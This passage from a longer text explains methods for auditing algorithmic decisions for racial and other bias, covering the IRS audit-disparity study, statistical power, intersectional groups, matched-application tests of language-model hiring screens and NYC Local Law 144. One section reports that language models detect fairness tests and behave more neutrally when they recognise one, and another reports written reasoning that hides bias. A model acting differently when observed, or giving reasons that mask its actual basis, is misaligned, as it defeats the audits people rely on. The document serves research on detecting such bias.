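The right answer depends on what the system responds to, which these data don't show. If it flags 10% of Black people and 5% of others, whatever their names or neighbourhoods, it would produce exactly 90 and 60 flags, and the line would be right. Weighting would understate the gap because it counts everyone as partly Black and partly non-Black. But if the system responds only to neighbourhood, flagging 9% of everyone in the first set and 6% of everyone in the second, weighting would be right and the line would exaggerate the gap.

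Counting everyone above 50% as Black gives a result that is too low in the first case and too high in the second. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that the error from this method also depends on the auditor's choice of threshold, whereas weighting has only one source of bias.

Without any assumptions, an auditor can learn almost nothing about the gap from the data in the example. The gap could be anywhere from −15 points, if none of the 150 flagged people are Black, to +15 points, if all of them are. Kallus and Mao (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that data of this kind generally cannot determine common measures of disparity.

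A linked sample, in which some people's actual race is known, can narrow the range by letting the auditor check two conditions. If Black people get more flags than others with the same predicted probability, weighting understates the gap. If people with higher predicted probabilities get more flags than others of the same race, the line overstates it. When both conditions hold, the real gap lies between the two estimates. When only one holds, the gap can lie outside them. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) extends these bounds to many other fairness measures, including false positive rates and others that compare only people with the same true outcome.

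Another approach gives a single estimate of the gap between groups. McCartan and colleagues say that errors in BISG generally make gaps look smaller than they are. Their correction assumes that surname is related to the outcome only through race. For North Carolina voters, the correction reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption could fail for decisions about money, since people of the same race with different surnames may differ in income.

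### Race and US tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) made the best-known use of these bounds in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns. They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group (an area of 600 to 3,000 people) to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black.

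Weighting by these probabilities gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Fitting a line instead gave a gap of 1.34 points. To check whether the true gap lay between these estimates, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. Both conditions for this held, and the researchers concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

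Registered voters in one state may not resemble taxpayers nationally, but the researchers got similar results in six other states and when they inferred race from location alone, so the evidence for a large gap is strong.

In the researchers' main calculation, about 70% of the overall gap came from differences among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. Among these claimants, the audit rate for Black people was 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for others. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audited claimants more often (1.45%, compared with 0.31% of other taxpayers). About three-quarters of the audits of claimants came from a computer program called the Dependent Database, which does not use race.

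Selective labels prevent ordinary audits from showing whether Black claimants were audited more often because they underpaid more. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers in detail for research. The researchers combined nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 with the ordinary audits to compare claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. At every level of underpayment, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants.

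The researchers then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants. Some simulations ranked claimants using the errors that auditors had found, which no tax authority can know beforehand. Others used a model's predictions.

| How the IRS chooses claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
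| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the model predicts reverses the gap because the two targets correspond to different mistakes. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, such as one who lived elsewhere for most of the year. Auditors found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. The largest underpayments mostly come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and those people are disproportionately not Black.

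This case resembles the health care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, except that the IRS hadn't overlooked a better label. According to public documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who don't qualify for credits. The researchers consider that priority a policy choice and note that Congress did not require it.

The target explains only part of the gap. Even perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.08 points, compared with the actual 1.96. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is a child's parent, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. The details of the real selection model are confidential, so the researchers built their own version. It produced a gap of 1.75 points, close enough to the actual gap to suggest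 that it imitates the real model reasonably well.

Pursuing all underpayment would cost more per audit because the share of audited claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these claimants cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The researchers estimate that the extra underpayment found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits at first.

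### How the IRS responded

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may make up a larger share of audited taxpayers than of the population. He said the IRS would use inferred race only to study past audits, never to choose whom to audit. A letter from an advisory subcommittee, published by the Treasury Department (2024), describes the changes he announced in September 2023. They included a different use of data on where children live and trials of two new selection methods, with a promise to publish the results.

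The IRS also cut the number of EITC audits. The division that conducts most of them started 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. This spares many people an audit but does not make selection more even. If audit rates of 3% and 1% both halve, the first group is still audited at three times the rate of the second.

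GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), from the audit office of the US Congress, identified a problem with the IRS's main measure of its audit selections, the "no-change rate", which is the share of audits that produce no extra revenue. When people don't answer its letters, the IRS usually disallows the credit and counts the audit as a success. Suppose 60 of 100 people don't answer, and of the 40 who do, 30 made a mistake and 10 were right. The no-change rate is 10% overall but 25% among those who answered. An agency that plans audits from past results could therefore learn to select people who don't answer letters, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. GAO made six recommendations, including recalculating the rate without the unanswered cases, and lists all six as open.

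By May 2025 the IRS was using a new scoring model but had no results from its two trials, and TIGTA criticised the agency for having no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reports that the new administration put the Treasury's equity team on leave within days of taking office in January, which probably stalled the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that staff cuts left the IRS without enough skilled employees to develop or support new AI tools. The IRS does not appear to have published results from either trial.

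### When a group is too small

Chance was hardly a concern in the tax study, which had 148 million returns, but most audits are much smaller. Suppose a system selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. With 50 people in each group, the *z*-test gives about 1.0, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96. At the same rates, *z* reaches 1.96 with about 190 people per group.

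Even 190 people per group is too few to rely on. If the true underlying rates are 50% and 40%, the gap in a sample will be smaller than 10 points about half the time by chance, and the audit will then miss the real gap. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real gap. Reaching 80% power here takes about 390 people per group. With 50 per group, the power is only about 17%.

A finding of "no significant difference" is not evidence of equality, because a small audit can miss a large disparity. With 50 people per group and an observed gap of 10 points, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29 points, which is consistent with both equal treatment and a very large disparity. A company could therefore pass this kind of test by auditing few people.

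An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor decides in advance what gap would be small enough to accept, say 5 percentage points, and concludes that the rates are close only if a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin. Even if the system selected exactly 45% of both samples, reaching that conclusion would take about 540 people per group.

Inferring race makes the shortage worse. In the example with probabilities of 80% and 20%, extending the line multiplies both the gap and its random error by 1/0.6, so the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many people to reach the same precision as if race were known.

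Very small groups need a different test. A Wald test divides the gap by a standard error estimated from the data, which works well in large samples. But if a system selects none of a group's six members, the estimated standard error for that group is zero, as if its selection rate were known exactly. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely gives a 95% interval for that rate of about 0.4% to 41%.

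Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses Wald tests for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. He also calculates the smallest gap an audit could detect at a given group size. He calls the range below that gap a "no-power zone", where the data can't rule out fairness. For selection rates around 45% and 80% power, the smallest detectable gap is roughly 28 percentage points with 50 people per group, 9 with 500 and 3 with 5,000. Publishing the smallest detectable gap next to each result would stop readers from mistaking a weak test for evidence of fairness.

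### Combinations of groups

Groups become small quickly when auditors combine characteristics, but they can't safely skip the combinations. Suppose a system produces these results:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 280 of 500 (56%) | 750 of 1,500 (50%) |
| Black | 180 of 300 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Both | 650 of 1,300 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 950 of 1,900 (50%) |

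Black women have a 20% chance of selection, less than half that of any other combination of race and sex, yet separate audits by sex and by race find no gap.

Elzayn and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in the tax data. Among EITC claimants, the racial gap in audit rates was far larger for unmarried men with dependents than for married couples or unmarried women. Among these unmarried men, the audit rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men than for others.

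Correcting a model for broad groups may leave such gaps. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes 2019 experiments in which common bias-reduction methods, including reweighting of the kind Amsterdam used, often satisfied tests for single characteristics but left substantial disparities across combinations of them. However, Ferrara found that standard measures frequently flag small combined groups because of noise alone and miss significant gaps in larger ones.

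### Searching for the worst-treated group

Four combinations are easy to check, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible groups. With twenty characteristics, there are about 3.5 billion.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Michael Kearns and colleagues, 2017) turns the search into a prediction problem. If a rule based on people's characteristics can predict the system's decisions better than a constant guess, the rule describes a group that the system treats differently. In the table, guessing "selected" for everybody is right 950 times out of 1,900. Guessing "rejected" for Black women and "selected" for everyone else is right 1,010 times. An ordinary machine learning program can look for such a rule without listing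 every group.

They measure a violation by multiplying the group's share of the population by the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate. This keeps the search from flagging tiny groups whose rates are extreme by chance. But in the table, the measure gives Black women (5.3% of people, 30 points from the overall rate) the same violation as white men (52.6% of people, 3 points from the overall rate). An auditor who uses this measure should also look at the distance on its own.

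Their method for training a fairer model takes a set of cases, a family of possible groups and a tolerance for violations. It then pits two programs against each other:

1. The "learner" trains a model to make accurate decisions.
2. The "auditor" searches the family for the group with the largest violation.
3. The learner trains again, with an added penalty for violations found so far.
4. The programs repeat steps 2 and 3 until no violation exceeds the tolerance, or until they reach a fixed number of rounds.

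The search in step 2 is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that beats guessing whenever some rule in the family does. No known method solves this quickly in every case, although standard learning programs often do well in practice. If both programs can solve their tasks, the number of rounds stays manageable.

The result is a random mixture of the models from different rounds, so two identical applicants may get different decisions. The method makes groups more equal partly by bringing back some of the inconsistency that automation was supposed to remove.

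Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, corrects scores instead of decisions. It requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen family, including overlapping ones. The inputs are the scores, the true outcomes, the family of groups and a tolerance:

1. Divide the scores into bands, such as 0.3 to 0.4.
2. Look for a group and a band in which the average outcome differs from the average score by more than the tolerance, ignoring combinations with too few people.
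3. Shift those people's scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such combination remains.

Suppose 200 members of a group score 0.3, but 90 of them (45%) have the predicted property. The correction raises their scores to 0.45. This kind of correction always reduces the mean squared error, by the share of people affected times the square of the shift. If every correction affects at least 1% of people and shifts their scores by at least 0.05, each one reduces the error by at least 0.000025, so a process that starts with an error of 0.25 must end within 10,000 corrections.

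Unlike the learner and auditor's contest, this procedure does not trade accuracy for fairness, at least on the data used for the corrections. But finding the next group to correct is just as hard in the worst case. If the recorded outcomes are biased, the procedure will calibrate every group's scores to those biased outcomes.

### The cost of testing many groups

A search through thousands of groups will find bad results even in a fair system. At the 5% level, 59,048 tests would produce about 2,950 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. For 59,048 tests, *z* would have to reach about 4.9 instead of 1.96. With selection rates of 50% and 40%, reaching 4.9 would take about 1,200 people per group instead of 190.

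The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used for the pymetrics data, is less strict than Bonferroni because it allows a small share of the findings to be false. It suits an audit that produces a list of groups for further investigation. Bonferroni is better when a single finding could lead to an accusation.

The Bonferroni correction is often stricter than necessary because the groups overlap so much. Every disabled woman over 50, for example, also belongs to the group of women over 50. A permutation test takes this overlap into account. The auditor shuffles the decisions at random among all the people, repeats the entire search and records the largest violation. After 1,000 shuffles, she knows how large a violation luck alone tends to produce. If the largest violation in the real data exceeds 95% of those from the shuffles, luck is an unlikely explanation.

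A simpler solution is to search one half of the data and test the best candidates on the other half. If the search finds three candidate groups, the correction has to cover only three tests. But each half has fewer people, which matters most for the smallest groups.

### Groups that nobody thought to name

With all these methods, someone still has to choose which characteristics to check. Amsterdam did not check its welfare model for bias against parents, and checking a list of protected characteristics would not have identified the people with irregular work whom Robodebt harmed.

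An auditor who knows the right answer for a sample of cases can search more widely by training a second model to predict the system's mistakes from everything in the file. A decision tree is useful for this because it splits people by one question at a time, so the auditor can describe each final group in words. A tree trained on a random sample of recomputed Robodebt debts and fortnightly pay records would probably have split early on the number of fortnights worked. The auditor could then have tested the pattern on cases that weren't used to build the tree.

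Text and images have no columns that auditors can use to split cases into groups. Auditors can instead group cases that the model represents internally in similar ways, look for clusters with many errors, and read or view the cases in them to work out what they have in common. Because people easily see patterns in random collections, it is safer to write down the suspected pattern, collect new cases that fit it, and check whether the error rate is still high.

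## Testing a system with matched applications

Real applicants differ in many ways at once, so an auditor who finds that a system rejects one group more often still has to work out why. An auditor can instead invent the applicants. If two sets of applications are identical except for the names, and a system accepts more of those with white-sounding names, the names must have made the difference. Social scientists call this an audit study or correspondence experiment. It doesn't require a record of who was qualified, because both versions of an application have the same qualifications.

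### How the method works

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Write realistic applications for a job, loan or benefit.
2. Make two versions of each that differ in one detail, such as the name. Using many names for each group keeps one unusual name from driving the result.
3. Randomise anything else that could matter, such as which version goes first.
4. Submit both versions and record the decisions.
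5. Compare the decisions within each pair.

A pair in which both versions succeed, or both fail, adds nothing to the gap. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only group A's version succeeds, and *c* the number in which only group B's does. The gap in success rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

With 1,000 pairs, *b* = 70 and *c* = 40, the gap is 3 percentage points and the standard error is about 1.04 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. If a quarter of the applications succeed, treating them as 2,000 unrelated cases would give a standard error of about 1.9 points, because only pairing removes the variation that comes from some jobs being easier to get than others.

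### Experiments on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan's faxed résumés, published in 2004, made this method famous. White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to a summary by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters applied repeatedly to the same 108 very large employers to find out which ones discriminate. They applied to up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each employer, every one in a different county. Most vacancies received eight applications in four pairs, with a day or two between pairs to avoid suspicion. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers randomised sex, age, education and work history separately, then counted any phone call, email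 or text from the employer within 30 days.

Researchers sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The estimated effect of a Black name was −2.05 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17. The standard error for the effect of sex, which the researchers did not balance within pairs, was 0.30 with the same number of applications.

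Discrimination varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers could identify 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants while limiting the expected share of false accusations to 5%. Men and women had almost the same contact rate overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Kline, Rose and Walters later named and graded 97 of the employers in *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

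Screening software probably does not explain the differences between companies, because the gaps were similar regardless of which outside firm ran a company's hiring website. The experiment stopped at the first contact, so it could not detect discrimination in interviews or job offers.

### What changes with software

Someone testing an employer can't submit the same résumé under two names without risking discovery, so the test estimates an average effect and rarely establishes what would have happened to a particular applicant. With software, an auditor can take a real person's file, change one input and run it again. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a single rerun shows whether changing that input changes the decision about that person. The auditor can repeat this for everyone on file with almost no extra effort.

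A language model can give different answers to the same application, so one changed answer proves little. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that setting the model's "temperature" to zero, as many researchers do, doesn't guarantee identical answers. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks words. An auditor should first rerun unchanged applications to measure how much the answers vary.

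Suppose a model's scores for the same résumé vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and changing the name lowers them by 1 point. With *k* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is 5√(2/*k*), so reducing it to half a point takes 200 runs of each. An auditor who needs only the average effect can instead run 200 different résumés once in each version, provided the name affects them all similarly.

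A system can often give different answers to the two applications in a pair without being biased. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the model GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white name in 1,382 of them and the Black name in 1,421, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Language models that screen applicants

Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results even on the direction of bias. Of the eight earlier experiments listed in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results.

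Part of the explanation may be that the models changed. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job advertisements and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. They tested 13 of the models for gender bias as well. These are five of the results, in percentage points:

| Model | Release | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
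| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap is almost the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates and four showed no clear racial gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave better first overcorrected the bias and then brought models closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the evidence of bias before the correction comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

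A model that looks neutral in a simple test can become biased when the prompt is more realistic. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet by adding details such as a real company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts told the models not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications, so reading it would not have exposed the bias.

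Measured bias can also depend on whether a model assesses applications separately or together. Lukk gave 14 models invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but put some minority groups slightly lower when ranking several side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, they found no significant differences in their 36 planned comparisons between groups after correcting for the number of tests. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white applicants was −0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

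This is good evidence that large gaps are not universal, but each of the three areas had only 12 basic profiles. In hiring, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported, but they could not do so in lending or triage.

### Salaries and mortgages

Two experiments from November 2026 found more bias, partly because they changed more than a name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but the men's also used words like "decisive" and the women's words like "empathetic". Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version. Each model's average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

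To separate the causes, the researchers took 300 résumés and swapped the names, titles and pronouns independently of the descriptive words. Male-coded words raised the estimated salary in all four retested models. The effect of the names, titles and pronouns depended on the model and the role assigned in the prompt. With the role of an ordinary recruiter, male names, titles and pronouns raised the estimated salary in three of the four models. With the role of a senior expert with fairness training, they raised it in only one.

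These results help explain why Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini favoured women, while Keita and colleagues found that it gave the male versions higher salaries. With the descriptive words held constant, the model showed no significant preference for a male identity, and the estimate leaned slightly towards women. The men's higher salaries therefore seem to have come from the descriptive words rather than the names.

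*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested mortgage decisions using 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The study paired each one with a copy that kept the applicant's income, debts and loan but substituted the details of a mostly white neighbourhood with similar relative incomes in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four small open models tested denied the originals significantly more often than the altered copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered copies.

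The fourth model, from Mistral, showed almost no gap in denials, but its reasons for them differed between the original and altered applications. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited "other", a reason an applicant can't do much with, in 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. Adding instructions against bias reduced some gaps and widened others.

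The size of these gaps probably does not apply to actual lending. The prompts stated each neighbourhood's minority percentage and left out credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. Real lenders had also rejected all of the original applications, so unusually many may have been near the models' cut-offs.

### When the test itself changes the answer

Models often detect fairness tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They identified the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when asked its purpose. A tie between identical applications is therefore weak evidence of how a model ranks real candidates, who are never identical.

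A disguised test gives the candidates in each prompt different qualifications and rotates the names across many prompts, so that every group gets the strong and weak applications equally often. Only 2% of the models' unprompted explanations identified this version as a fairness test. In Lukk's experiment, models divided $10,000 among applicants, and the racial disparity was $36 in obvious tests and $121 in disguised ones.

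The answer options can also hide a bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes conflicting audits of JEV, one of the models in Ul Haq and colleagues' hiring study. One audit found no demographic effect, partly because the model could answer "don't know". Another found that the model made confident, stereotyped choices when this option was removed. The order of candidates also matters. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. An employer should therefore test the exact model, prompt and answer format it uses, with the order of candidates randomised.

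### What a changed name can miss

A name may suggest a person's income, education or nationality as well as their race, and a reader may respond to any of these. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between first names within the same race and sex. This makes class a less likely explanation, but it does not rule it out, since a reader might associate all the distinctively Black names with lower incomes. The study also tested only employers, and a language model may have learned different associations.

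A test that changes only the names on applications misses bias triggered by other signals of race, such as the applicant's college. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and instead added membership of an alumni network, at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The models inferred race from the college and became biased.

A system can pass a name test perfectly and still produce very unequal results. The pymetrics software never received applicants' names, so swapping them could not have changed its recommendations, yet many positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. An auditor therefore needs both matched applications and selection rates for real applicants.

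The choice of test applications also affects the size of the gap. Suppose a model takes 2 points off one group's scores and accepts everyone who scores at least 70. The penalty changes the outcome only for people in that group whose unpenalised score is at least 70 but below 72. If 4% of the test applicants are in that range, the gap is 4 percentage points, but if all the test applicants score above 80, the gap is zero. Auditors should include plenty of borderline cases, and they shouldn't assume that the resulting gap applies to applicants in general.

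Artificial applications may also differ from real ones in style. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write applications and nine evaluate them. The evaluators consistently favoured applications written by certain models, regardless of the candidate's quality, and tended to favour their own. An auditor who generates every test résumé with one model may be measuring how the system treats that model's prose.

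A résumé with no name is not a neutral baseline for telling whether one group gains or the other loses, because leaving out the name can also affect the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored résumés with names below the nameless version, and others scored them above it.

### Which differences should stay fixed?

Applications that differ only in age are hard to write. If a 65-year-old has the same ten years of experience as a 30-year-old, an employer may wonder what she did for the other decades. If her work history is longer, the applicants differ in experience as well as age. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, met a similar problem when it changed patients' gender. It left out pregnancy and other conditions linked to sex because changing the gender would have made those patients medically implausible.

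These practical problems raise a deeper question about what fairness requires. Suppose members of group B go to worse schools, which lowers their test scores by 10 points, and an employer hires anyone who scores at least 75. A woman from B scores 70. Changing only the group on her application leaves her score at 70, so the employer rejects both versions and passes the matched-application test. But if she had grown up as a member of group A, she would have scored 80 and got the job.

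In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard called counterfactual fairness, under which this rejection is unfair. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, allowing for everything that her group membership affects. Let *A* be the group, *X* the rest of the file, *U* the background traits that don't depend on the group, and *Ŷ* the decision. The standard requires, for every outcome *y* and every other group *a*′,

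P(*Ŷ*ₐ(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*ₐ′(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*).

The subscript shows which group the calculation assigns to the applicant. The auditor infers her background traits from her file, changes the group, recalculates whatever depends on the group, and compares the decisions. In the example, the auditor infers that she would score 80 without the effect of her school.

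The employer could satisfy this standard by adding 10 points to the score of everyone in B. Two people who both scored 70 would then get different decisions because of their group, so the employer would fail a matched-application test and might also be committing disparate treatment. Passing one test can therefore mean failing the other, because matched applications test only whether the employer itself treats people differently, while counterfactual fairness also requires it to make up for what happened before they applied.

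Critics object that nobody can check the calculation. The data may show that B's members score 10 points lower on average, but not that schools caused the whole gap or what this particular woman would have scored. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes a deeper objection, that one cannot switch a person's race while keeping the rest of the person the same, because race consists partly of the social experiences that the calculation treats as its effects.

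Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues showed in 2022 that common causal definitions of fairness usually lead to policies that are worse on every relevant goal than some alternative. In college admissions, for example, a different policy could typically admit a class that was both more diverse and academically stronger.

A compromise is to let group membership affect a decision through some routes but not others. An employer might accept differences that come from job skills but not those that come from an address. Keita and colleagues cite a 2026 project called PopResume that separates disparities in this way. Someone still has to decide which routes are legitimate, which is easy for job skills but not for a degree from an expensive university.

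### "The Illusion of Fairness"

Data from matched applications can also expose faults in the usual ways of removing bias. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used data from an earlier experiment that sent 40,208 invented résumés to US employers. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The age groups had comparable qualifications, so unbiased employers should have called them back at the same rate.

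Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers. They then tried a common remedy, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both groups had the same callback rate. To judge the result, they subtracted the older group's false positive rate from the younger group's. A false positive here is someone the model selects who has no callback in the test data.

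Like any test on biased labels, this one treats the employers' discrimination as correct. If the model selects a good older applicant whom an employer ignored because of her age, the selection is scored as a mistake, and if it selects a younger applicant whom an employer called back only because of his age, the selection is scored as a success. Both scoring errors make the model look less biased against older people than it is.

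The researchers therefore repaired the test data. For each résumé, they estimated how much being younger raised the chance of a callback. They removed callbacks from the younger applicants whom age had helped most and gave callbacks to the older applicants whom it had hurt most, until the two rates were equal. For one type of model, a random forest, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Training data | Test data | Younger minus older |
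|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 |
| Rebalanced | Original | −3.1 |
| Rebalanced | Repaired | +4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 |

Rebalancing seemed to have overcorrected on the original test data, where the model favoured older applicants, but on the repaired data the same model favoured younger ones, by 9.5 points for a neural network. When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the rebalanced random forest's gap was −3.8 points on unrepaired test data and +13.3 on repaired data.

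Repairing the training data as well reduced the random forest's gap by 60%, from 4.2 to 1.7 points. Its AUC fell by about one percentage point. None of the models predicted callbacks well even before the repairs, with AUCs below 0.6 (0.5 is guessing).

The case against testing on biased labels is strong, but the exact gaps depend on how the researchers repaired the labels. The design of the original experiment justifies making the callback rates equal, but it doesn't identify which individuals lost a callback because of their age, so the researchers had to estimate that. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the original data and tested on the repaired data, so it doesn't establish how much rebalancing helped.

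An auditor could avoid the repair with a simpler check, running the résumés through a model and comparing the share of each age group that it selects. The age groups in the experiment have comparable qualifications, so a difference in qualifications can't explain a gap, whereas it might with real applicants.

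## What required audits check and what the law asks

Researchers, journalists and the agencies themselves chose to carry out most of the tests described so far. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The law requires the auditor only to compare selection rates.

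### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, software does this when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

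If a tool selects or classifies applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. The auditor then calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover age, disability or pregnancy.

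The data can come from the employer's own use of the tool or from a pool of several employers who use it, even for different jobs. If there is too little of this "historical data" for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use "test data", which the law defines as any data that isn't historical.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish a summary of the results on its website, with the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown and the date it first used the tool. The employer must also notify candidates. But the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating the law. A different agency decides whether the tool violates the city's discrimination law.

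### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, presented at the FAccT conference in 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit. The city keeps no public collection, so the researchers searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

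| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Used historical data | 75% of reports |
| Used test data | 16% of reports |
| Gave no identifiable date of first use | 86% of audits |
| Did not identify the job or position | 62% of audits |
| Lacked race or sex for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| Had at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| Had at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |

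A ratio above 1 should be impossible, since the law divides each group's rate by the highest rate. It usually meant that the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group.

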